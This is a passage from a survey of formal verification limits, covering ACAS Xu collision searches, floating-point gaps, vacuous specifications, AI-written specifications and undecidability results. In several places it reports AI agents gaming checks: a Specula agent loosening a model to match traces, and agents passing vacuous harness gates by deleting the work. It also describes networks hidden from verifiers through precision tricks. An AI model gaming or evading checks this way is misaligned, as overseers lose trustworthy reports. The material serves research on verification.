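Bak and Tran first simplified the network's job by state quantization, which means rounding the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. Their first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Every state in a grid cell then leads to the same advisory, so a computer can find that advisory by running the network once, without analyzing its neurons. They then searched backward from the collisions:

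1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions into small sets. The first grid gave 4 sets of positions, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, or 1,267,200 combinations.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on the grid cells in that earlier region, and keep only the parts where a network would really have issued that advisory.
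4. Repeat the process from those parts. If nothing remains, no encounter can end in that collision. If the search reaches a distance above 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore replayed each encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay did not end in a collision, the researchers made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original system.

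### A turn into the intruder's path

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks produced collisions too. In one case, the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. In a more troubling case, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second, and an intruder was approaching from behind at the same altitude at 1,100 feet per second.

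| Seconds from start | Distance between aircraft | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 ft | Clear of conflict |
| 7 | 54,540 ft | Weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 ft | Strong right |
| 59 | 2,359 ft | Weak right |
| 61 | 254 ft | Strong right |

The ownship had already cleared the intruder's path, and the turn brought it back. Given their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if neither had turned. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of risk could hide such a case, because it compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can score well by preventing many collisions even if it causes a few new ones. Engineers still have to decide whether the property they verify should allow this, even after they include the whole flight in the model.

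The search shows that collisions are possible but not how common they would be. Bak and Tran also ran simulations with starting conditions drawn uniformly from the operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one in 88,000 runs ended in a near mid-air collision. Real traffic is not distributed uniformly, so this is not an accident rate. The simulations also missed some kinds of collision that the backward search found. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, the fastest ownship involved in a collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the search found a case at 882.

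When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. The model also checks for collisions only once per second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross a danger zone 1,000 feet wide in half a second. The search found a collision in the original system with the ownship at 964 feet per second, just below the range covered by the proof.

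The networks were an early prototype, as the paper's title states. Bak and Tran did not analyze the lookup table or later versions of ACAS Xu, so the collisions are not evidence against them.

The earlier proofs did not meet harm coverage. All ten properties concern the network's scores, and none labels a state bad because the aircraft are too close, so they allow a state in which the two aircraft are 254 feet apart. Adding distance to the bad states requires a model of how aircraft move, which makes the simulation condition difficult to meet. Pilots react late, sensors make errors and intruders turn, and Bak and Tran's model includes none of this. These omissions would seriously weaken a proof of safety. They matter less for the collisions, because one collision under ideal conditions refutes the claim that the system is safe in all the conditions it was designed for.

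### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs about neural networks treat the networks' values as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and need rounding after most operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives small examples, such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in single precision because the format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The order of operations can also change the result. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The network on an aircraft can therefore produce an output that the real-number model doesn't contain, so the simulation condition fails even if the property is the right one.

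Researchers have known about this gap for years. Reluplex itself uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee correct results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed how to find inputs that make a network running on a real computer violate a property that a verifier has certified.

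In an honestly trained network, rounding is most likely to matter where two advisories have nearly equal scores. A malicious developer can make its effect much larger. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden components that respond to the precision or order of the computer's operations. These networks behave well in real-number arithmetic but can give completely different answers on the chosen hardware. None of the verifiers the researchers tested detected this.

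The 2026 competition changed its rules because of a related problem. In earlier years, the judges accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only approximately, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. A counterexample now overrules another tool's proof only if it satisfies the constraints exactly when the judges run the network with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible without making them valid for other computers. Bak and Tran's method avoids reasoning about rounding inside the network by running the network on each grid cell. Even so, its safety proofs carry over only to aircraft whose computers give the same advisories as the one used for the proof.

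### Feet, angles and network inputs

Engineers reason about feet, headings and turns, while a network takes in and returns lists of numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between these descriptions the embedding gap. They divide the proof for a complete program into three parts. The first shows that the network satisfies a property stated in terms of its numerical inputs and outputs. The second shows that the property still means what the engineers intended after translation into and out of those numbers. The third shows that, given the first two, the whole program is safe. Verification tools usually deal only with the first part.

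A simple case is a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 1 or 0. To save computing time, people often let the proof cover every number from 0 to 1, including values such as 0.97 that have no meaning for the program. This can cause a false alarm, where the verifier reports a failure at one of these meaningless values.

In ACAS Xu, an intruder directly behind the ownship has a bearing of π or −π radians, so two nearly identical positions can be at opposite ends of the network's input range. In one of Bak and Tran's collisions, the bearing jumped from one end to the other a few seconds before impact, and the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. They think this jump probably caused the collision. A proof that small changes to the inputs never change the advisory would not rule out this switch, because the two bearings are numerically far apart.

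The scores are also easy to misread, because the lowest score marks the best advisory. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes the same property as requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the best advisory, and calls the network unsafe when that score is the lowest. Under this reading, a network is unsafe if it correctly reports that a distant, slow intruder poses no threat. A tool can check either inequality, and the numbers alone don't show which one the engineers meant.

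Even the choice of network depends on a translation. The system uses the time until loss of vertical separation to choose which network to run, not as an input to any network. Katz and colleagues list 40 seconds as the sixth of the nine values for this time, while Bak and Tran list 50 seconds and switch networks accordingly in their published encounters. The difference doesn't affect proofs about the sixth network, but it may change a simulated flight, because the system would switch to that network at a different moment.

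One remedy is to make the translation part of the specification. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language in which engineers write properties in units such as meters and include the function that converts values in those units into network inputs. Software then generates the version of each property that a verifier needs. The conversion can still be wrong, but engineers can read it in one place.

### Closed-loop proofs since then

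Some closed-loop proofs existed before Bak and Tran published the collisions they found. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved safety for simpler systems inspired by ACAS X, under limits on how the aircraft could move. When they relaxed those limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared. Bak and Tran note that the horizontal version had smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber and colleagues (2024) studied networks that issue vertical advisories, with no limit on the length of the encounter. They proved some of the networks safe, but found another that issued an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more just after one to climb at that rate.

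Unlimited time is still difficult for automatic tools. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, report that tools which analyze a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited period, and slow down quickly as the period or the system grows. They divide the work instead. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the model of the world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole system, they choose a simpler property ψ of the network and prove two statements:

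ψ(N), and for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

An automatic verifier proves the first statement, and people prove the second with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of their reasoning. The second statement does not depend on the network's weights, so if someone retrains the network, only ψ(N) needs a new proof.

Their main example is a car that a network steers in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The property ψ is an inequality over a box, like the ACAS Xu properties: if the latest sensor reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ are both between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's change to the car's sideways velocity must be within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀.

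This is enough because the car's earlier position and velocity cancel out when one substitutes the network's output into the equations of motion. The next position then depends only on the change in the wind (at most 1), the sensor errors (at most 0.75 in total) and the network's deviation (less than 1.25), so the car is always less than 3 units from the middle of the road. Its next sensor reading is less than 3.25 from the middle, which puts the network's next input in the box again, and the same argument applies at every later step. The ACAS Xu properties have no second proof like this connecting their boxes to a flight.

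Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in four proof assistants and used the same approach for a medical device whose state changes continuously. Both results still depend on W. For instance, the model of the car has no step in which a gust changes the wind by 2 units.

The 2026 competition also includes problems that model motion. One group, called cersyve, combines the network, the control policy and the equations of motion into a single file. The task is to determine whether a safety condition continues to hold from every state in a bounded region. Another group concerns the stability of a small drone with four rotors. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them, so that the tools could handle the problem. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and engineers need separate evidence of how closely a real drone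 follows it.

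## Specifications that hold for the wrong reason

The model of the car in a crosswind contains no gust that changes the wind by 2 units. In that model, "after a gust of 2 units, the car stays on the road" is therefore true, and so is "after a gust of 2 units, the car leaves the road". A verification tool would report both as proved. Researchers call this vacuity and have studied it most in model checking, where a program searches all the states that a model can reach.

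### When nobody can send a request

The standard example is the property that a grant eventually follows every request, where a request might be a program asking to use a printer. In temporal logic, which describes how things change over time, the property is:

G(request → F grant)

G means "at every moment", and F means "at that moment or a later one". *Regular Vacuity* (2005) notes that this property holds in a model where nobody ever sends a request. It holds there even if the component that should issue grants is broken.

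Ilan Beer and colleagues proposed an efficient way to detect such cases for a limited class of properties by checking whether every part of the formula affects the result. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to more expressive languages. They say a formula passes vacuously in a model if it holds there and has a subformula that can be replaced with anything without changing the result.

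Nobody has to try every replacement. "Grant" occurs only once in the formula, and the formula is hardest to satisfy if grants never come, so it is enough to replace "grant" with "false":

1. The formula becomes G(request → F false).
2. "False" is not true at any moment, so "F false" is never true either. The formula now requires that no request ever occurs.
3. In the model without requests, this is the case. The new formula holds, so "grant" made no difference and the original passed vacuously.

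Replacing "request" with "true" makes the formula hardest to satisfy, because it then requires grants to keep coming forever. The two replacements give different results in different systems.

| System | Original formula | "Grant" replaced by "false" | "Request" replaced by "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requests and no grants | holds | holds | fails |
| Requests may come or stop, and grants come only in response | holds | fails | fails |
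| Requests may come, and a timer issues a grant every second | holds | fails | holds |

The system with the timer also passes vacuously, because it issues grants whether or not anyone asks. Its designers may have wanted that. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that one could strengthen without making them fail. They say such properties often point to a problem in the model, its environment or the property itself. Someone still has to check each case for a problem.

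The replacement test misses some results that are vacuous in the wider sense, such as the proof that the hospital assistant never brings the running total below 0 mg. If one replaces "the total is at least 0" with "false", the formula fails, so the test gives no warning. To find this fault, an engineer has to change the assistant and see that the property still holds. (The replacement test also works on some theorems, if one asks whether a word such as "safe" could stand for anything at all.)

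### Specifications written by AI

Programmers can now ask an AI model to write a program, its specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. The verifier checks the program against the specification, but no step checks whether the specification matches what the programmer wanted.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a short Java method that switches letters between upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. An AI model wrote a precondition, which states the inputs that the proof covers, and a postcondition, which states what the output must be. The verifier accepted both. But the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so "b" could become "Q", and it allows any output for an uppercase letter. The precondition also excludes valid characters such as "+".

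*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents make such mistakes, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. For each problem, an agent received a description in ordinary language and had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The agent did not have to write the program. It could test its work on three sample cases and had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes.

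A specification is faithful if it allows exactly the inputs and outputs that the original problem allows. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into code and ran it on an average of 234 cases, most of which the agent had not seen. The specification should accept valid inputs and correct outputs and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs.

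The paper illustrates the possible errors with a search problem. Given a sorted list of numbers and a number k, a program must return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list.

| Error in the specification | Case that reveals it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Each number must be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A program that fails on repeated numbers can pass |
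| The list need not be sorted | It accepts the list 3, 2, 3 | A correct program can fail |
| The answer can never be −1 | It rejects −1 when k is 24 and the list has no 24 | A correct program can fail |
| Any position of k will do | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program can pass |

Specification errors that let a faulty program pass verification are more dangerous than those that make a correct program fail, because the programmer at least learns from a failure that something is wrong. The dangerous errors correspond to the two conditions for applying a proof to the world. A precondition that excludes valid inputs violates the simulation condition, because the real program will receive inputs that the model doesn't contain. A postcondition that accepts wrong outputs violates harm coverage if those outputs are harmful. In the extreme case, no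 input satisfies the precondition, so every program passes, just as every system passes when nobody can send a request.

The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The rate was 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 21.5% and 25.5% for three open-source models. Many of the open-source models' specifications failed because they did not compile, so their low scores partly reflect difficulty writing valid Verus code.

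Agarwal and colleagues found three recurring faults. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, such as a guarantee that a solution exists. Some accepted wrong outputs, such as a pair of numbers with a common factor when the problem asked for a pair without one. Others rejected valid outputs. For one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated condition about unions of intervals that excluded correct answers, while Opus 4.6 wrote a simpler specification that was correct.

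Models can make these mistakes on problems they are able to solve. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications for 187 problems that have a single correct output for each input, but it wrote correct Python programs for 153 of them.

Testing only on cases that a specification should accept would have missed many of the errors. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all of those cases for 76.6% of the problems, almost 19 percentage points more than its full score. Model review was not reliable either. GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications and approved 49.

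Contest problems are probably easier to specify than most real tasks, because they come with carefully stated requirements and an official program that checks answers. If an AI model translates a hospital's privacy policy into logical rules for an agent, the hospital has no official program to check those rules. Even for contest problems, a specification that passes every test may contain an error that no test covers.

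### Models that omit what the system does

AI models also write formal models of existing software. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that these formal models often omit important behavior and include states that the real system never reaches. The omissions violate the simulation condition and can make a faulty system look safe, while the extra states cause false alarms.

Specula is a system of AI agents that reads a program's source code, writes a model of it in the specification language TLA+, and looks for bugs by model checking. To find omissions in the model, the agents add logging to the program, run it, and check whether the model can reproduce each recorded trace. If it can't, an agent repairs the model.

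However, an agent can pass this check by making the model too permissive. In one case, an agent was modeling Kudu, a database that keeps copies of a log on several servers. A leader sends new entries to the other servers, and once an entry is committed, the servers must not lose it. To reproduce a trace, the agent changed the model so that a server always overwrote the end of its log when a message arrived. The trace then matched, but in the model a delayed message could erase a committed entry. The real program removes entries only when they conflict with the leader's.

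Specula therefore also checks each repaired model against properties that the system should have. In the Kudu case, the model violated the rule that no two servers may have different committed entries at the same position, which exposed the bad repair. It makes sense to use both checks because a model that can do anything reproduces every trace but violates these properties, while a model that does nothing satisfies every property of this kind but fails to reproduce the traces.

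Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The agents had to repair the model in all 48 cases and revise the properties for 36 systems. On a benchmark of five systems, the models scored 100% for reproducing the real programs' behavior, compared with 70% for the same AI model without Specula. A weaker AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much worse even with Specula. On average, the model checker could run only about half of the actions in its models. Properties about an action that can never happen can pass vacuously.

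The properties come from the same agents, which infer them mainly from the system itself. About 87% of the properties cite the program's code and comments as evidence. This helps avoid false alarms, but a property based on the code can inherit the code's weaknesses. For example, databases of this kind are supposed to save a committed entry to permanent storage. MongoDB can be set up to report an entry as committed when most servers hold it only in memory, and Specula replaced the usual property with a weaker one that allows this. The new property describes MongoDB's design correctly, but someone who relies on "committed" to mean that data will survive a power failure could still lose data without any violation of the property.

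### Acceptance checks that pass when there is nothing to check

Many AI agents run inside a harness, software that gives the agent tools, lets it make repeated attempts and decides when the task is finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies the checks that make this decision, which it calls gates. A gate is vacuous if it passes when the work it should examine is absent or empty. An agent can satisfy such a gate on its first attempt by deleting the work.

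One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' own gates had this fault. The agent's task was to correct a set of financial transactions, and the gate checked that debits equaled credits and that every transaction had a category. An empty ledger passes both checks, since debits and credits are both zero and no transaction lacks a category. The instructions prohibited deleting transactions, but the gate did not check for deletions. They fixed it by listing the original transactions and requiring that all of them remain.

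Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched documents for citations to the law reports on a reference list, then checked them against the same list. The search missed a fake citation to a report that wasn't on the list, so the gate had no citations to examine and found nothing wrong.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates for 57 of the 69 tasks in their catalogue by damaging finished work and checking whether the gates rejected it. They found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. The paper describes all 47 as vacuity, but its own breakdown doesn't support that. In 34 cases, a gate accepted defective work, including 14 where it still did so after a partial repair. In 11 cases, a gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work, and in two it rejected good work. The share of gates that were vacuous can't be worked out from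 the 47 either, because that figure counts defects rather than gates.

After the repairs, the gates rejected all 209 damaged pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not treat this as proof of quality, because they had used the same tests to guide the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways and left the gates unchanged, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged pieces. This figure covers every kind of wrongful acceptance, not just vacuity, and applies only to the researchers' own gates. It still shows that a perfect score can be misleading when the check was corrected against the same tests.

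The paper describes a related fault, self-attestation, in which the thing being examined supplies the answer. One check required a written reason for each decision but relied on the text's own report of whether it was empty. A specially built piece of text could falsely report that it wasn't. Requiring the reason to exist would not have helped, because it did exist. The researchers fixed this by having the harness measure the text directly.

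### A theorem about the wrong problem

A similar fault occurred in mathematics in November 2025, when Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős Problem 124 in the proof-checking language Lean. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer follows from a known result, though nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found a proof within hours. The proof is correct, but it settles an easier problem than the one Erdős presumably had in mind. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the public collection that the formal statement came from, reports that the statement also included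 an extra assumption by mistake. This did no harm, because Aristotle's proof did not use the assumption.

### What each check can find

To look for such faults, engineers can run a vacuity check, change the program to see whether the proof breaks, test the specification on cases with known answers, or have someone else write the specification independently. The hospital's rule that no patient may receive more than 10 mg of a drug in any 24 hours shows how these methods differ.

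| Fault in the dosing proof | Vacuity check | Changing the program | Known good and bad cases | Independent restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the environment model, nobody ever asks for too much | finds it | finds it | only if the cases also test the environment model | only if the second author also models the environment |
| The property limits single orders, while the program also checks the total | misses it | finds it | if a case has two orders of 8 mg | if the second author reads the rule correctly |
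| The property and the program both limit only single orders | misses it | misses it | if a case has two orders of 8 mg | if the second author reads the rule correctly |
| The property and the program both count by calendar day | misses it | misses it | if a case has orders on both sides of midnight | if the second author counts any 24 hours |
| An allergic patient can die from a permitted dose | misses it | misses it | misses it | misses it |

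The vacuity check takes the least work because it needs only the model and the formula. If no request in the model could take the total above 10 mg, "the assistant refuses every excessive request" still holds when "refuses" is replaced with "false", so the tool gives a warning. But the tool gives no such warning when a wrong limit affects the result.

Changing the program to test its specification is a form of mutation testing. Suppose the assistant's code checks the 24-hour total, but the specification limits only single orders. If an engineer deletes that check and reruns the proof, it still succeeds, which shows that the specification never required the check. This test would not reveal the gap if the programmer had also forgotten about the total, because there would be no check to delete.

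*MutDafny* (Amaral and Mendes, 2025) automated this method for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The tool makes 40 kinds of changes to a program. Amaral and Mendes ran it on 794 programs, examined some of the changes that verification had failed to catch, and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code. Scores based on this method can mislead, because a proof can also fail for reasons unrelated to the specification. In *Spec-Harness*, an empty specification scored 0.09 instead of 0 because the verifier could not complete an unrelated check on one altered program.

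Cases with known answers can reveal a misunderstanding that the program and the specification share. A pharmacist who marks two orders of 8 mg on the same morning as unacceptable would reveal that the limit applies only to single orders, but only if the pharmacist thinks of that case. Software can generate some bad cases. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) alters correct programs, for instance by swapping plus and minus, and finds inputs where the altered program behaves wrongly. Altering a correct output directly may produce another correct output, as *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) points out. If a task asks for any divisor of 12, changing the answer from 3 to 4 does not make it wrong, and a test that expects the specification to reject 4 would fail a good specification.

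Independent restatement works best when a rule is ambiguous or easy to misread. If one engineer totals doses by calendar day and another over any 24 hours, comparing their versions will show that they treat 8 mg at 20:00 and another 8 mg at 02:00 differently. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) applies this idea to two AI agents, one that writes eligibility rules in Dafny and another that must independently reconstruct them in a program. The second agent can cheat by calling the first agent's rules, so the researchers search its code for such calls. They also use mutation testing, because two agents can agree on a specification that is too weak.

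Agreement between two people's formalizations is also weak evidence if both relied on a faulty text. Two people who formalized Problem 124 from a paper that omits a condition could agree and both be wrong. Sometimes the text does not settle what its author meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle first proved one reading of a vague problem. Participants in an online forum then worked out which version Erdős had probably intended, and an AI model extended the argument to cover it.

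Formal Conjectures combines several of these methods. Its maintainers have corrected 291 faulty statements in a collection that now holds 7,559. More than a third of the entries are simple facts that test whether the definitions behave as expected. The maintainers also regularly have AI systems try to prove or disprove the statements, and most successes reveal a mistake in the statement. Safety engineers could likewise treat a surprisingly easy proof as a reason to reread the property.

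All four methods miss the allergic patient because the specification describes only the times and sizes of orders. Every term in the formula can make a difference, and every change to the dosing rule can break the proof. A pharmacist who adds the patient as a bad case must record it as "one order of 8 mg", which is also the record of a good case. The pharmacist might then realize that something is missing, but only by thinking about the patient as well as the record. A second author might also think of allergies, but the hospital's written rule doesn't mention them.

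Agarwal and colleagues could check that their encoding lost nothing. They had an AI agent write one program to convert each contest case into the specification's types and another to convert it back, and they required the result to match the original text exactly. This was possible because the text of a contest case contains everything that matters to the problem. The same check would not work for a list of a patient's orders, because the list leaves out facts about the patient that can't be recovered from it.

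## Theorems that compliance cannot be verified

Some papers prove that no verifier can certify every compliant behavior. These theorems also depend on how the behavior is encoded. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes a single interaction as a string of bits containing the input, the AI system's output and the policy, such as a rule about a car's stopping distance. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity, however much computing power it has.

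### Compliant and complex

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A string recording a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

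Hasan's theorem is about a formal theory T that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list one after another. Let P(x) mean that the output in x complies with the policy. The theorem says that, once n is large enough, T proves no statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose T proves such a statement for some large n.
2. Write a program that lists T's proofs until it finds one of a statement in this form, with this n, and then prints the x in that statement.
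3. The program consists of a fixed part of c bits, which describes T and the search, and the number n. If c is 1,000,000 and n is 1,000,100, writing n takes about 40 bits, so the program has about 1,000,040.
4. Since this program prints x, K(x) is at most about 1,000,040. But T proved that K(x) is more than 1,000,100, and T proves only truths.

The argument is correct, but it does not depend on what compliance means. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a theory cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n, so it cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" either. The proof stays the same if P(x) is replaced with "the output violates the policy" or "x contains an even number of ones", just as one could replace "grant" in a model without requests. With the first replacement, it shows that no verifier could certify all complex violations.

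Hasan defines verification as proving P(x) alone, and T may well prove P(x) without being able to prove that x is complex. Suppose x contains hours of camera data, an eight-bit number for the stopping distance in meters, and the policy "the stopping distance is at least 30 m". A verifier can certify x by comparing the number with 30, and any theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove the result, whatever the camera recorded. Of the 256 possible distances, 226 comply, so the example also meets Hasan's assumption that compliant strings are plentiful. The verifier can certify every compliant instance, including the most complex ones, so Hasan's corollary is false for this policy.

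*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) calls a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output of a language model and passes every permitted one. It shows that if the model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can correctly determine whether any given output violates it. For example, a policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but one that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one is not.

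Hasan's conclusion holds for some policies, such as "the program in the output never deletes a file". No procedure can list all the programs that comply, so every sound verifier misses infinitely many of them. Only finitely many strings have complexity below any given bound, so some of the missed programs are arbitrarily complex. But the verifier fails because of the word "never", and it misses simple programs too.

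Hasan recommends attaching a proof of P(x) to each output, which can save the verifier a long search. But by the corollary, some instances of P(x) have no proof in T, so for those outputs there would be no proof to attach.

### Rice's theorem and the programs it needs

Other negative results encode a whole program instead of a single interaction. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, not on the program's text. For example, "outputs 0 for every input" is semantic. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives "has at most 100 states" as an example of a property that is not semantic and that anyone can check by counting. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program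 whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever emails a patient's chart to an outsider. For any program M, one could write a new program that runs M without sending anything and then, if M finishes, emails a chart to an outsider. The new program emails a chart exactly when M finishes, so the checker would reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every M, so the checker cannot exist. Rice's original theorem covers the results that programs return, but a program can send an email and then run forever without returning anything. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version for sequences of actions.

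The proof works only if the checker has to handle the new program for every possible M. A safety model may include steps that never happen, because they cause only false alarms. In an impossibility theorem, cases that never happen are a defect, because the theorem applies to a real verifier only if the verifier could encounter the cases used in the proof. The same rule against disclosing charts can therefore be undecidable or decidable, depending on which programs the checker has to handle.

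| What the verifier must judge | Can an algorithm always answer correctly? |
|---|---|
| Any program, however long it runs | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Any program, for its first million steps | Yes, by running it for a million steps |
| One fixed network with bounded inputs | Yes, by checking every input |
| Each email just before a program sends it | Yes, if the verifier has a list of outsiders, sees every email and can stop it |

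A language model in use has fixed weights, a limited input length and numbers of limited precision. It therefore has finitely many possible inputs, and Rice's theorem does not apply to the question of whether any of them produces a forbidden output. Amer and colleagues note that an exact guard exists whenever outputs have a maximum length, though it may be impractical to build. Errors are unavoidable for undecidable policies, but they show that for any given distribution of outputs, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted.

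Researchers disagree about what Rice's theorem implies for alignment. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use it to argue that nobody can check an arbitrary AI model for alignment. They recommend building systems that always halt from operations already proved to be aligned. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes only one fixed system checkable. An AI that modifies itself might turn into any finite structure, and by a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. This reply assumes that the modifications are unrestricted. If developers check each new version before it runs, they again have only one fixed system to check at a time. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) uses a different formalism and concludes that Rice's theorem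 cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

Even for systems that modify themselves, what verification can achieve depends on the kind of check. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares two gates for approving modifications. When safe and unsafe modifications look partly alike, a gate that classifies them by appearance can keep its total risk finite only by limiting how much useful change it allows. A gate that requires a sound proof of safety avoids this limit because it can approve some safe modifications without ever approving an unsafe one.

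### Decidable but slow

Checking every input is possible in principle for one network, but it can take far too long. For networks built like those of ACAS Xu, a verifier can instead check each region of input space where the network is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and seven layers, six of them hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the limit is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹.

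Froese and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. They also argued that going through the regions is essentially the best possible method, but their argument assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026.

The hypothesis says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above 0. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for n variables to satisfy a list of conditions of the form "this or this or this". Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm needs only about 2^(n log log n/√log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation,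 which Anthropic formalized in Lean.

The claim that going through the regions is essentially optimal has therefore lost its support, though it may still be true. The NP-hardness result never used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a further result by Froese and colleagues didn't either. That result shows that, under another standard assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of inputs. The hypothesis implies this assumption, so there is now one less reason to believe the assumption. In practice nothing has become faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

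*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proved that the hard cases do not depend only on exact coincidences among a network's weights, which a little random noise would destroy. Even after noise of about 0.0005 is added to every weight, no verifier that is always right can have polynomial average running time for every starting network, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP. This result does not use the Exponential Time Hypothesis either. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and the tools in the 2026 competition solved most of their problems.

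### Soundness, generality and tractability

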